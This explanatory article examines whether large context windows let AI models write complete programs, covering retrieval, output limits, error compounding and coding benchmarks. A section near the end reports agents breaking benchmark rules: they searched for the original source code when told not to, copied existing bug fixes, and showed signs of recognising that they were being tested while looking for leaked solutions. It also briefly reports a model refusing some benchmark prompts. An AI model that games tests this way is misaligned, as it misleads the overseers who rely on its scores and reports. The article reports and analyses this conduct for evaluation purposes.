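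Plain text search works very well for finding exact names. In *Better Call Grep* (2026), a model wrote its own search commands to find code that would help it complete a line. It reproduced function and variable names more accurately than it did with embedding-based retrieval, and each search took less than 0.02 seconds. Embedding-based retrieval can return the wrong function when two have similar purposes, a mistake that text search avoids by matching only the exact name.

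### Why most coding tools search

The simplest reason for an agent to search a codebase instead of loading all of it is that many projects don't fit in the context window. An agent that searches can work on a project of any size. It also reads the current files every time, while a retrieval index has to be updated whenever the code changes. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues list Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI among the tools that search, and Cursor among those that use an index.

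Developers also have reason to prefer a missing file to an irrelevant one. *CodeGrep* (2026) argues that an agent can often find a missing file with another search, but an irrelevant file stays in the window and distracts it. The paper therefore scores search results with a formula that favours precision:

F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

As in the GraphWalks scores, P is the share of returned files that are relevant, and R is the share of relevant files that are returned. If two files are relevant, a search that returns only one of them scores 0.83. A search that returns both, along with two irrelevant files, scores 0.56.

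Searching also gives access to code outside the repository. Most programs depend on libraries written by other people, so even a prompt with the entire codebase leaves out code that the program runs. *OctoLong* (Paul, Helm and colleagues, 2026) started from single Python files and collected the functions and classes each file used, then the ones those used, across libraries. After up to 15 steps, the median collection was about 373,000 tokens, and the largest 1% exceeded 9.7 million. An agent can instead open a single library function when it needs one.

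Benchmarks may overstate how well searching agents perform, because many popular repositories are in the models' training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) removed the features by which a model could recognise a repository, and results on SWE-bench fell by 6.0% to 14.4%. The agents also took more steps, and spent most of the extra ones looking for the right code. They may have similar difficulty with a company's private codebase, which would also be unfamiliar to the model.

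### The case for loading everything

The best reason to load the whole codebase is that the model doesn't have to guess what to look for. In the renaming example, the search failed because the programmer didn't know that the export script built function names as it ran. More searching helps only if something prompts the agent to search for the right thing. Loading it all also avoids the handovers between agents that caused many of the errors in the retrieval comparison.

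A single-prompt system is also simpler to build. Agentless solved only 11% of the SWE-bench bugs when the researchers first switched it to Gemini 1.5 Pro, because the model's answers didn't match the format it required. It reached 32% after they adapted it. *Putting It All into Context* argues that a single prompt needs less of this adjustment, and that the approach will improve as models get better at using long inputs.

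That prediction may be coming true. The comparisons of full prompts with agents all used models from 2025 or earlier, which predate GPT-6 Astra and its near-perfect retrieval scores. Irrelevant files may distract a newer model less, which would remove one of the main arguments against including them.

Cost is also becoming less of an objection. In 2025, a full prompt cost $2.60 per bug, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. The researchers estimated that caching would reduce this to about $0.73 for repeated requests about the same code. The saving is most reliable when the code doesn't change, such as when a new employee asks questions about a finished program.

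For small projects, such as a game of 5,000 lines, it makes little difference whether the prompt includes the whole codebase or an agent opens the files itself. An agent that opens every file ends up with the same code in its window.

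## How much a model can write, and how errors add up

The argument's fourth premise is that a model can write as much as a project needs. The first models that could read a million tokens could write only about 8,000 in one answer. The leading models of late 2026 can write at least 128,000, so a small program fits in a single answer. But each additional line is a chance to make a mistake. A model that gets 99.9% of its lines right would almost never write a 7,400-line program without an error, unless it can fix what it wrote.

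### Output limits at the end of 2026

Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 accepted a million tokens but could write only 8,000, or about 800 lines of code, in one answer, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on their successors. A developer could show Gemini 1.5 Pro a program of 100,000 lines, but the model would have needed at least 125 answers to write it out. Google raised the output limit to 64,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5, and Gemini 3.7 Flash still has that limit.

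Anthropic raised its output limit from 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4 to 128,000 for all four of its current models, including the small Haiku 5.5, according to its *Models overview*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also has a limit of 128,000. DeepSeek's V4 models can write up to 384,000 tokens, according to *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*, a survey by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the largest output limit. It can write up to 1,048,576 tokens, 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* for the Chinese technology site DoNews. The input and the reasoning share the same window, so a specification of 4,000 tokens would leave room for at most about 104,000 lines of code.

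Anthropic lets some models write longer answers in batch requests, which customers submit together and collect later. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and four older models can write up to 300,000 tokens this way, but Anthropic doesn't list Fable 5.1 among them. Batch answers usually arrive within an hour and are half the normal price, according to Anthropic's *Batch processing*. A 300,000-token answer from Opus 5 would cost $3.75.

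The table converts these limits into lines of code. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the model uses half of its output for reasoning.

| Model | Output limit in tokens | Lines at ten tokens each | Lines if half goes to reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64,000 | 6,400 | 3,200 | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 128,000 | 12,800 | 6,400 | Anthropic |
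| GPT-6 Astra | 128,000 | 12,800 | 6,400 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, batch requests | 300,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 384,000 | 38,400 | 19,200 | Morph |
| Gemini 4 Argon, after a 4,000-token specification | 1,044,000 | 104,000 | 52,000 | 杨 |

Reasoning counts toward the output limit even when the user never sees it. Anthropic charges for it at the output price, and OpenAI has done the same since its first reasoning model in 2024. Developers can't turn reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.1, which sets the amount itself. Writing the median E2E-SWE project, which is 7,360 lines or about 74,000 tokens long, would leave the model about 54,000 tokens for reasoning.

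That margin could be much smaller, because it depends on the estimate of ten tokens per line. Anthropic says a million tokens on its current tokenizer hold about 2.5 million characters. If that ratio also holds for code, a line of 44 characters takes 17.6 tokens, and the same project takes almost 130,000, slightly over the limit even without counting reasoning tokens. Google's marketing implies an even higher figure of about 33 tokens per line, since it equates a million tokens with 30,000 lines (Simons, 2026, *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*).

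A coding tool may also set a lower output limit than the model's maker does. If the limit cuts a program off in the middle of a function, the program usually won't run. In the forum post *Antigravity caps all models at 64k output tokens*, a user reported that Google's coding program Antigravity stopped Claude Opus at 65,535 tokens, about half of what the model could write. The user had started testing because long answers kept breaking off.

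### Why models used to write short answers

A model with a high output limit may still write short answers, because it learns from examples when to stop. It ends an answer by producing a special token that means "stop". After training a model on a huge collection of text, developers train it further on sample requests with good answers. People who write these samples seldom produce ten thousand words, so the model learns to end its answers after a page or two.

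Yushi Bai and colleagues tested this explanation in *LongWriter* (2024). They trained the same model on sample answers of up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, then asked each version for much longer texts. The longest answers came to about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. All three versions had the same architecture and context window, so the length of the sample answers had limited the length of the output.

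The researchers solved the problem by training on longer samples, which they first had to create. They had an existing model write an outline with a word count for each part, then write the parts in order with access to the earlier text. Joining the parts produced 6,000 sample answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on these and ordinary samples could write more than 10,000 words in one response.

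Developers also train on long outputs when they build reasoning models. The model writes these outputs itself as it tries problems whose answers a program can check, and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. Models trained this way often learn to write thousands of tokens of reasoning, because checking their own steps helps them get the answer right.

A model that can write a long answer may still get it wrong. *LongGenBench* (2024) asked ten models for texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, such as a description of a 100-storey tower in which particular floors had to have particular uses. All ten struggled to follow the instructions and did worse in the longer texts. *LongProc* (2025) tested outputs of up to 8,000 tokens that a program could check, including code written from line-by-line instructions. Models that anyone could download often failed at 2,000 tokens, while GPT-4o did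 well until about 8,000.

Both tests used models that are now long out of date, and their longest outputs were a quarter of what Claude Fable 5.1 can write, so the tests are weak evidence about current models. They do show that a model can write a certain number of tokens long before it can keep that many consistent, much as with reading.

### The compounding argument

Suppose a model gets each line right with probability p, and a program has n lines. If a mistake in one line doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another, the chance that the whole program is free of errors is:

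P = pⁿ

For a program of 7,400 lines, about the size of the median E2E-SWE project, the chance of having no errors at p = 0.999 is 0.999⁷⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.06%, which is roughly one attempt in 1,600. With p = 0.9999, the chance is about 48%. The table gives the same calculation for an 800-line program, which Gemini 1.5 could have written in one answer, and for one the size of FastAPI.

| Chance that a line is right | Errors expected in 7,400 lines | No errors in 800 lines | No errors in 7,400 lines | No errors in 52,500 lines |
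|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 7.4 | 45% | 0.06% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 0.74 | 92% | 48% | 0.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.07 | 99% | 93% | 59% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a version of this argument in talks since about 2023. He applies it to tokens instead of lines, and concludes that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in a long enough answer.

The same formula is good news for anyone hoping that models will improve. Akshit Sinha and colleagues turned it around in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to ask how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to some level s:

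n = ln s / ln p

A model that gets 99.9% of lines right has an even chance of writing 693 lines without an error, and one that gets 99.99% right has the same chance of writing 6,931. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model write programs about ten times as long at the same odds. The two models would be hard to tell apart on a test of single lines, because their scores would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

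The argument assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and both assumptions are doubtful for programs. For example, a model that misreads one sentence of a specification may get 70 lines wrong for the same reason. If this happens in one program out of ten and the other nine have no errors, the average is 7 errors per program, close to the 7.4 in the table's first row, yet 90% of the programs are error-free. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many programs work, unless the errors are spread evenly.

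### How early mistakes affect later ones

One error can also lead to another. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words, each with a number. At every turn it gets some of those words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Even models that were nearly perfect on the first turn got worse in later turns.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more often the model made a new one. Larger models had the same problem. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text consistently, because sloppy work is usually followed by more sloppy work.

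This effect does not change the chance of an error-free program, which depends only on how often the model makes an error when everything before it is correct. It increases the number of errors after the first one. Suppose a model writing a 7,400-line program gets 99.9% of lines right until its first error and 99% from then on. The first error comes after about 1,000 lines, and the remaining 6,400 lines contain about 64 more. The program ends up with about 65 errors instead of 7.4, and is much harder to repair.

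Length also reduced accuracy on its own. Even when every earlier answer in the record was correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This means p in the formula falls as n grows, so a long program is even less likely to be error-free than the table suggests.

Models that reasoned before each answer did about as well when their earlier answers were full of errors as when they had none. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps of the task in a single answer, while some very large models without reasoning managed only a few. But adding numbers is much simpler than writing software, and a model can easily correct a wrong total by recalculating it. A bad decision about how to divide a program into files is harder to undo, because the later files are built around it.

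### One pass or many turns

The assumption that errors are final fits a model that writes a whole program in one pass, because it can't delete any token of its answer. It can draft and correct code in its reasoning first, but that uses up part of its output limit, and it still can't run anything. Suppose the program is a game in 20 files. The third file saves the player's health as "hp", but the fourth reads "health" when it loads a saved game. Nothing alerts the model to the mismatch, and the remaining 16 files may rely on either name.

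An agent working in many turns could test saving and loading a game as soon as both files exist. The program would crash with a message about a missing "health" entry, and the agent would change one word. That correction takes perhaps 20 tokens of output, while rewriting a whole 400-line file would take 4,000.

Testing and repair can make an error-free program much more likely, even if the model gets no better at writing each line. If each round of testing finds and fixes half of the remaining errors, the program with 7.4 expected errors will have an expected 7.4 × 0.5⁵ = 0.23 after five rounds. The chance of having none rises from 0.06% to about 79%, or to about 69% if one fix in ten introduces a new error.

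GPT-5-nano fixed bugs only when it worked as an agent, which is some direct evidence that multiple turns help, although the answer format also put the single pass at a disadvantage. Companies now advertise their models' ability to work over many turns. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 tests its work as it goes and can work on an engineering problem for days. According to 杨, Gemini 4 Argon worked on an open-source project overnight without help and cut the time it needed to prepare a session by 40%. These examples come from the companies themselves, which don't report how often such attempts fail.

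Working in turns also makes the output limit much less important, because the limit applies to each request separately. An agent that writes 300 lines per turn could finish the median E2E-SWE project in 25 turns without coming near even the 8,000-token limit of 2024. Morph argues that coding agents reach the output limit before they fill the context window, which is true of an agent that tries to change many files in one answer. Working in turns does make the session longer and adds input to pay for, especially since newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning and Anthropic counts it as input.

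Writing a small program in one pass is still reasonable. With Claude Fable 5.2, 7,360 lines would cost about $3 in output, plus the reasoning, and the user can ask for another attempt if the result is bad. One pass makes less sense near Gemini 4 Argon's limit. At 100 tokens per second, generating a million tokens takes almost three hours, during which the model can't test even its first file.

Errors still compound when an agent can repair its work. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines tests of agents by the evaluation group METR. The agents could run and correct their code, but their success rates fell on longer tasks roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the work. At such a rate, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 0.4% of eight-hour ones.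 Ord's data came from models of 2025 and earlier, and an agent that works for days must have a far lower failure rate. But we would expect the same pattern if agents fix most of their mistakes and miss a few.

Most of the mistakes that remain are ones that testing doesn't reveal. Suppose an agent's tests can detect 80% of the errors in the 7,400-line program. The other 20% amount to 1.5 errors on average, so the chance of a flawless program can't rise above 23%, however many rounds the agent runs. To raise that limit to 90%, the tests would have to detect about 98.6% of the errors.

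Crashes are easy to detect because the program stops with an error message. A wrong rule is harder to detect, especially if the agent wrote both the program and the tests from the same misreading. For example, a chess program that lets a king castle out of check can play a hundred games without crashing, and its tests will pass if the agent wrote them to allow the move too.

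## Complete programs from a specification

The argument's last premise is that the software a model writes works as a whole. Four benchmarks published between December 2025 and October 2026 test this by giving an agent a description of a program and running hidden tests on what it builds. No agent fully reproduced more than 5 of the 104 Python libraries in the earliest benchmark. Claude Opus 5 completed about two thirds of the 186 projects in the latest one, which have a median size of 7,360 lines. Fairer tests account for some of that difference, but the models also improved a great deal while their context windows stayed the same size.

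### Python libraries from a written description

In *NL2Repo-Bench* (December 2025), an agent has to write an installable Python library from a single document. Each document describes an existing open-source library of 300 to 120,000 lines. Annotators ran a scanner to list every function and class in the original code, then described what each one takes in, returns and does. The document also gives the folder structure. Yang and colleagues object that an agent with this much information is only filling in a skeleton, so the task leaves out most of the design work.

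The library's own developers wrote the hidden tests, and the main score is the average share of tests passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 40.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and almost the same in two others. It scored 51.8% on libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% on those above 4,000. Models rarely passed all of a library's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 did so most often, for five libraries, although its average score was slightly lower.

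Many libraries failed because Python couldn't load them. If an agent left out the file that marks a folder as part of the package, for example, even correct code in that folder was unusable. Other libraries had functions whose names or arguments differed from those the tests expected.

Some agents also stopped too soon. GPT-5 did not declare its work finished in 84.5% of the tasks, often because it paused to ask whether to continue and nobody was there to answer. Its score of 21.7% is therefore a poor measure of how well it programs. In tests that limited the number of turns, scores rose steadily as the limit increased from 50 to 200.

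### The same functions in another language

In *RepoZero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made agents rewrite code in a different programming language to try to prevent them from copying code they remembered. In 400 tasks the agent rewrites part of a Python library in JavaScript, and in 200 it rewrites C or C++ code in Rust. Each task starts from a script that calls between 1 and 20 functions of the original library. The agent gets a description of those functions and four worked examples, and may not use outside packages.

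The hidden tests run the new code on about 40 inputs per task and compare its output with the original's, character by character. Any difference fails the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, solving 54.7% of the JavaScript tasks and 47.6% of the Rust ones. These scores probably overstate how well it would rebuild an entire library, because a task covers only the functions that one script calls.

About 40% of the programs that ran gave wrong output, so running without a crash was weak evidence that a program was correct. Some programs failed the four examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to agents losing track of requirements during long sessions, which would mean the agents failed to use information in their context windows. They did not test that explanation, and an agent that never ran the examples would fail in the same way.

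The harness mattered more here than in *NL2Repo-Bench*. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 26.1% of the JavaScript tasks in one harness and 43.8% in another, mini-SWE-agent. Zhang and colleagues think mini-SWE-agent manages the context better, although Yang and colleagues chose it because it does little.

Testing produced the clearest gain. The researchers added a second agent that wrote new test inputs, ran the original library on them to get the correct outputs, and reported any mismatches to the first agent. After two rounds, one of DeepSeek V3.1's scores rose from 26.1% to 42.9% and another from 43.8% to 52.1%. A developer building something new has no original library to run and would have to work out the correct outputs from the specification.

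### Programs rebuilt from their behaviour

ProgramBench, also from May 2026, has agents rebuild 200 programs ranging from 212 to 2.7 million lines, with a median of 8,635. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't open the program file to see how it works. It chooses the programming language and the whole design. To rebuild a compression tool, for example, it has to think of running the original on a damaged file to see what it prints.

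None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested fully reproduced any program, so the researchers also counted programs that passed at least 95% of their tests. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that mark on 3.0% of the programs (six), Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models never did. A program with the median number of tests, 770, can fail 38 of them and still reach 95%, and those 38 could include every test of one important feature.

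The agents had up to six hours and 1,000 turns per program, but in 98.1% of the runs they submitted their work before time ran out, so they usually stopped because they wrongly judged that they had done enough. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per program and wrote nearly all its code in a single turn, at an average cost of 33 cents. Sonnet 4.6 used 868 commands and cost $27, yet it did worse than Opus 4.7, which used 157.

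These results were out of date within about a week of publication. By the time John Yang, the paper's first author, discussed the release in an interview with the data company Snorkel AI, a GPT model had solved a task. SuanNi identifies the model as GPT-5.5 at its two highest reasoning settings in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*.

A score listed for Claude Fable 5 on ProgramBench may largely reflect the work of the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers found Fable 5 refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The article's chart gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench.

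### Projects with every tested behaviour written down

In E2E-SWE, from October 2026, the agent works from a specification that covers every behaviour the hidden tests check, so it doesn't have to discover what the program should do. For each project, a software engineer working with a language model wrote the tests first and then the specification, which leaves the choice of files, data structures and algorithms to the agent. The projects are in 11 programming languages and include parsers, database tools, network software and simulations.

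Ding and colleagues ran each of 13 models four times on every project, in a simple harness with no internet access. The second column of the table gives their main results. The last column gives the share of libraries in *NL2Repo-Bench* that the same models fully reproduced in runs by Ding and colleagues. Turns and tokens are averages per project in E2E-SWE, and reasoning includes all output except tool calls.

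| Model | E2E-SWE, pass@1 | Turns | Output tokens | Reasoning tokens | *NL2Repo-Bench*, fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 120 | 263,000 | 180,000 | 22.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 56 | 175,000 | 124,000 | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 68 | 93,000 | 48,000 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 88 | 209,000 | 158,000 | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 72 | 117,000 | 69,000 | 8.7% |
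| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 60 | 118,000 | 80,000 | 12.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 98 | 157,000 | 87,000 | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 177 | 231,000 | 170,000 | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 95 | 171,000 | 110,000 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 141 | 166,000 | 105,000 | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 220 | 120,000 | 38,000 | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 138 | 191,000 | 139,000 | 9.6% |
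| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 85 | 115,000 | 60,000 | 8.7% |

The best models built most of these projects correctly in one attempt, with no human help after the specification. The 13 models tested did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model, so the best score available by the end of 2026 is probably higher. *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026) gives that model's output price as $50 per million tokens, so the output for an average attempt costs about $8.75.

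Part of the gap between E2E-SWE and ProgramBench comes from the number of tests. A model with a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all 38 tests of the median E2E-SWE project 68% of the time, but all 770 tests of the median ProgramBench program only 0.04% of the time. The actual effect is smaller because real failures are not independent, and one wrong function can make fifty tests fail. Still, a score that requires every test to pass is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

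Ding and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at several reasoning effort settings. Both models solved more projects at each step from the lowest setting to the second highest. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 used many more tokens without solving more projects.

### How much the window mattered

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the testing of Claude Opus 5, lists ProgramBench as the only benchmark under "Long context". The category makes sense because building a program takes a long session, but a model can also fail the benchmark for reasons unrelated to the session's length.

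*NL2Repo-Bench* makes the strongest claim for large windows. It credits the lead of Claude and Gemini largely to their million-token windows, and calls window size "necessary but not sufficient". Its own figures make it doubtful that such large windows are necessary. The specification took about 18,800 tokens, the code between 10,000 and 50,000, and the conversation about 90,000, which comes to less than 160,000. That would fit in the 256,000-token windows that the paper attributes to most of the other models. DeepSeek-V3.2, with only 128,000, outscored both Kimi K2 and GPT-5, which had larger windows. The models also differ in more than window size, so the leading ones may just have been better at programming.

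E2E-SWE offers a better comparison because several of its models have the same context window. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 can both take in a million tokens, but Opus 4.6 solved 22.6% of the projects and Fable 5 solved 65.3%. Claude Opus 5 solved three times as many as Opus 4.6. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, puts Opus 5's window at a million tokens too.

Ding and colleagues capped each run at a million tokens and did not use compaction. No run reached the cap, so when Opus 4.6 failed, its window still had room for the specification, the code and the rest of the session. The model may have overlooked something in that text, but missing text did not cause the failure. This is strong evidence against the third premise for projects of this size.

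Fable 5 differed from Opus 4.6 mainly in how much it planned. Excluding reasoning, Opus 4.6 wrote about 83,000 tokens of code and commands per project and Fable 5 wrote about 52,000, but Fable 5 reasoned more than three times as much. Its longest stretch of reasoning typically came in the second turn, before most of the code existed. The amount of reasoning can't fully explain how many projects a model solves, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of them with only 48,000 tokens of reasoning.

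The output limit was a tighter constraint than the context window. Fable 5's longest stretch of reasoning in a project had a median length of 63,000 tokens, and it exceeded 104,000 in a tenth of the projects. At the next higher effort setting, requests often failed because the model exceeded the limit of 128,000 output tokens per request, so Ding and colleagues had to use a lower setting. Working in turns spreads the code over many responses, but a model that plans a project in a single response still needs a large output limit.

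Small windows are still inadequate. Opus 5 produced an average of 263,000 tokens per run in output alone, more than a 200,000-token window could hold if the harness kept all of it. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 93,000. Projects of about 7,000 lines seem to need between 100,000 and several hundred thousand tokens, depending on the model. For projects of 100,000 lines or more, the code alone can fill a million-token window.

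### Faulty tests

A hidden test can reject a correct program. For example, a specification might require an error message when a file is missing, while the test accepts only one wording. Such faults are common even in benchmarks for small tasks. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 bug-fixing tasks that models kept failing, which found that 59.4% of the tasks had a serious fault in the tests or the description. A whole project has many more requirements than a bug fix, and one unfair test is enough to make the project unsolvable under pass@1.

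Faulty tests probably explain much of the low scores on *NL2Repo-Bench*. GPT-5.6 Sol fully reproduced 8 of its 104 libraries and Gemini 3.6 Flash reproduced 9, although GPT-5.6 Sol solved five times as many E2E-SWE projects as Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model did worse on *NL2Repo-Bench* than on E2E-SWE, even though the libraries are smaller projects. Ding and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks are impossible in practice, because developers' own tests can depend on internal details that a correct new version need not share. They have an interest in showing that their benchmark is better, but it is hard to see why else models with such different scores on E2E-SWE would score about the same on easier projects.

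To look for faults in E2E-SWE, language models first compared each specification with its tests. Agents then attempted the projects, and reviewers examined every failed test to decide whether the program or the test was wrong. After the repairs, a final audit of 744 attempts by four models found an unfair test failure in 29 of them. Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts into successes, about 4% of the attempts that failed. The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the four models under review, but its mistakes would have to be very large to change the overall result.

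The repairs also made the specifications unusually complete. Most people who ask for a program don't say what it should do with an empty file or two users with the same name, so an agent has to guess or ask. The E2E-SWE scores come from tasks where someone had already settled these questions, with a working original to consult.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an essay written when the leading models were failing the benchmark, argues that nobody could solve it because the agent never sees the tests and can't know everything they check. Yang and colleagues had partly answered this in the ProgramBench paper. The agent can run the original program on any input, so it can discover every behaviour a test checks. They also audited all 200 programs and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation.

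GPT-5.5's success shows that at least one program was possible to solve. But an agent may not think to look for a behaviour, even if it could discover it. A program may have thousands of combinations of options, and the agent cannot know which few hundred affect its score. This could be one reason Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs but did not pass every test on any program.

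### Memorised source code

All four benchmarks draw on public code, which may be in the models' training data. An agent that appears to build a program could therefore be mostly reproducing one it was trained on.

Ding and colleagues split each generated program into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and measured the share that also occur in the original. This share exceeded 50% in 30 of the 186 projects for Fable 5, 25 for Opus 5 and 24 for Opus 4.8. In the most extreme cases it was about 98%, which is only possible if the model recalled the original code. Eight of the other models had no project above 50%.

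Reproducing the original code from memory helped surprisingly little. Fable 5's solve rate was only 0.6 percentage points lower on projects where its code overlapped heavily with the original than on the rest. Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher on such projects, but they made up only 25 of 186, so excluding them would lower its overall score by little more than one point. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the projects, although its overlap never exceeded 14% on any of them. The overlap measure would miss a remembered design written in different words, so memory could still have helped in subtler ways.

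Changing the programming language is another way to test for memorised code. When Yang and colleagues required agents to use a different language from the original program's, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower on ProgramBench, but all three GPT models gained 4.2%. More of the agents switched to Python, which may have suited the GPT models better than the languages they had chosen themselves. The Claude models' lower scores are consistent with some reliance on memorised code, but these models may also have been weaker in the new language.

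Ofir Press, one of ProgramBench's developers, answers the objection more simply by pointing out that scores on the benchmark began near zero, which would not have happened if models had memorised the answers (Press, 2026). This argument is convincing for the models of May 2026, but less so for any later model that scores well above zero.

### Looking up the answer

An agent with internet access can download the original program instead of recalling it. Yang and colleagues repeated ProgramBench with internet access and told the agents not to look up the source code. A panel of nine language models judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. Most of the violations were searches for the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the programs for the three models with the highest rates, so the true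 rates are uncertain.

The problem is as serious in tests of bug fixing. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by the coding tool company Cursor. For 63% of the bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, it had found the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to each project's history and restricted internet access.

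The main results of ProgramBench and E2E-SWE come from agents without internet access, which removes the easiest way to cheat but may not remove every way. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later described agents gaming the benchmark even with the internet blocked. In Snorkel AI's own tests on 50 software tasks, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognizing that it was in a benchmark in 49% of attempts, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. These signs tended to accompany searches for leaked solutions. Neither finding measures how many successes depended on cheating.

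### Few files and long functions

Programs that pass the tests can look very different from the ones people write. Yang and colleagues compared the 207 ProgramBench attempts that passed at least 75% of their tests with the original programs. The models' versions had a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The four models examined wrote between 10% and 29% as many functions as the originals had, and their functions were longer, by an average of 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

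Missing features and the choice of language probably explain some of the difference in length. A program that fails a quarter of its tests may lack a quarter of the features, and the tests don't cover everything the original does. The models often chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C or Rust for the same work. On E2E-SWE, too, models generally wrote less code than the original developers, but Ding and colleagues found no strong relation between the size of a program and whether it passed. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 wrote programs of similar size, but Sonnet 5 solved almost twice as many projects.

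Putting everything in a few files gives a model fewer connections between files to get wrong and lets it reread the whole program as needed, since 1,173 lines at ten tokens per line are only about 12,000 tokens. People divide programs into many small parts partly so that they can change one without rereading the others. Hidden tests check only how the program behaves when run, so a single tangled file can score as well as a careful design, and any drawback appears only when someone tries to change the program later.

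## Projects larger than the window

The projects in E2E-SWE all fit in a million-token window. In 2026 agents also built programs several times larger than that, including a web browser of more than a million lines, or about ten million tokens. Each agent had only a small part of the browser in its window and relied on summaries, notes, tests and other agents for the rest.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses x for everything in a session so far and Π(x) for the part the model sees at the next step. Retrieval and compaction are different choices of Π. When the session fits in the window, Π(x) can equal x, and any other choice leaves out part of the session.

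Suppose an agent starts building an online shop and decides on the first day that all functions will pass prices as whole cents, because fractions of a dollar cause rounding errors. A price of $19.99 is therefore passed as 1999. Weeks later, an agent writes the refund page. If it doesn't know about the rule and passes 19.99, the customer gets back about 20 cents.

### Compaction

In compaction, the model summarises its work when the session nears the window's limit, and the harness opens a new window that starts from the summary. In a 2025 description quoted by the forum user simianwords, OpenAI says its model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max repeats this process until it finishes the task.

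In the shop example, the summary might record that the payment code is finished and passes its tests but omit the rule about cents, leaving the agent with no sign that anything is missing. If each compaction keeps the rule with probability r, the rule survives k compactions with probability rᵏ. An agent that works through 20 million tokens compacts about 20 times in a million-token window and about 100 times in a 200,000-token window. At r = 0.95, the rule has a 36% chance of surviving in the larger window and a 0.6% chance in the smaller one. Real losses are less random, since a model may keep a fact it recognises as important through every summary, but a larger window still means fewer occasions to lose it.

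In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab object that compaction assumes an agent can safely forget some early details. OpenAI now also acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves.

### Notes and plans in files

An agent can also write the rule in a file, which outlasts any window. The rule can still get lost if the agent never writes it down, a later agent doesn't open the file, or the file is so long that the rule has no effect.

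*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI first put all its guidance for agents in one big file. The file took up context needed for the task and the code, and it soon filled with outdated rules that agents couldn't tell from current ones. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and logs of decisions. Automatic checks verify the links between documents, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

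Cursor also keeps its agents' notes short. Wilson Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents had to rewrite their scratchpad frequently instead of adding to it. This keeps old plans from piling up, but each rewrite can drop the cents rule, just as a compaction can. A later version of Cursor's system has a shared guide written by the agents. Every new agent automatically gets the guide's index, but the guide has a line limit.

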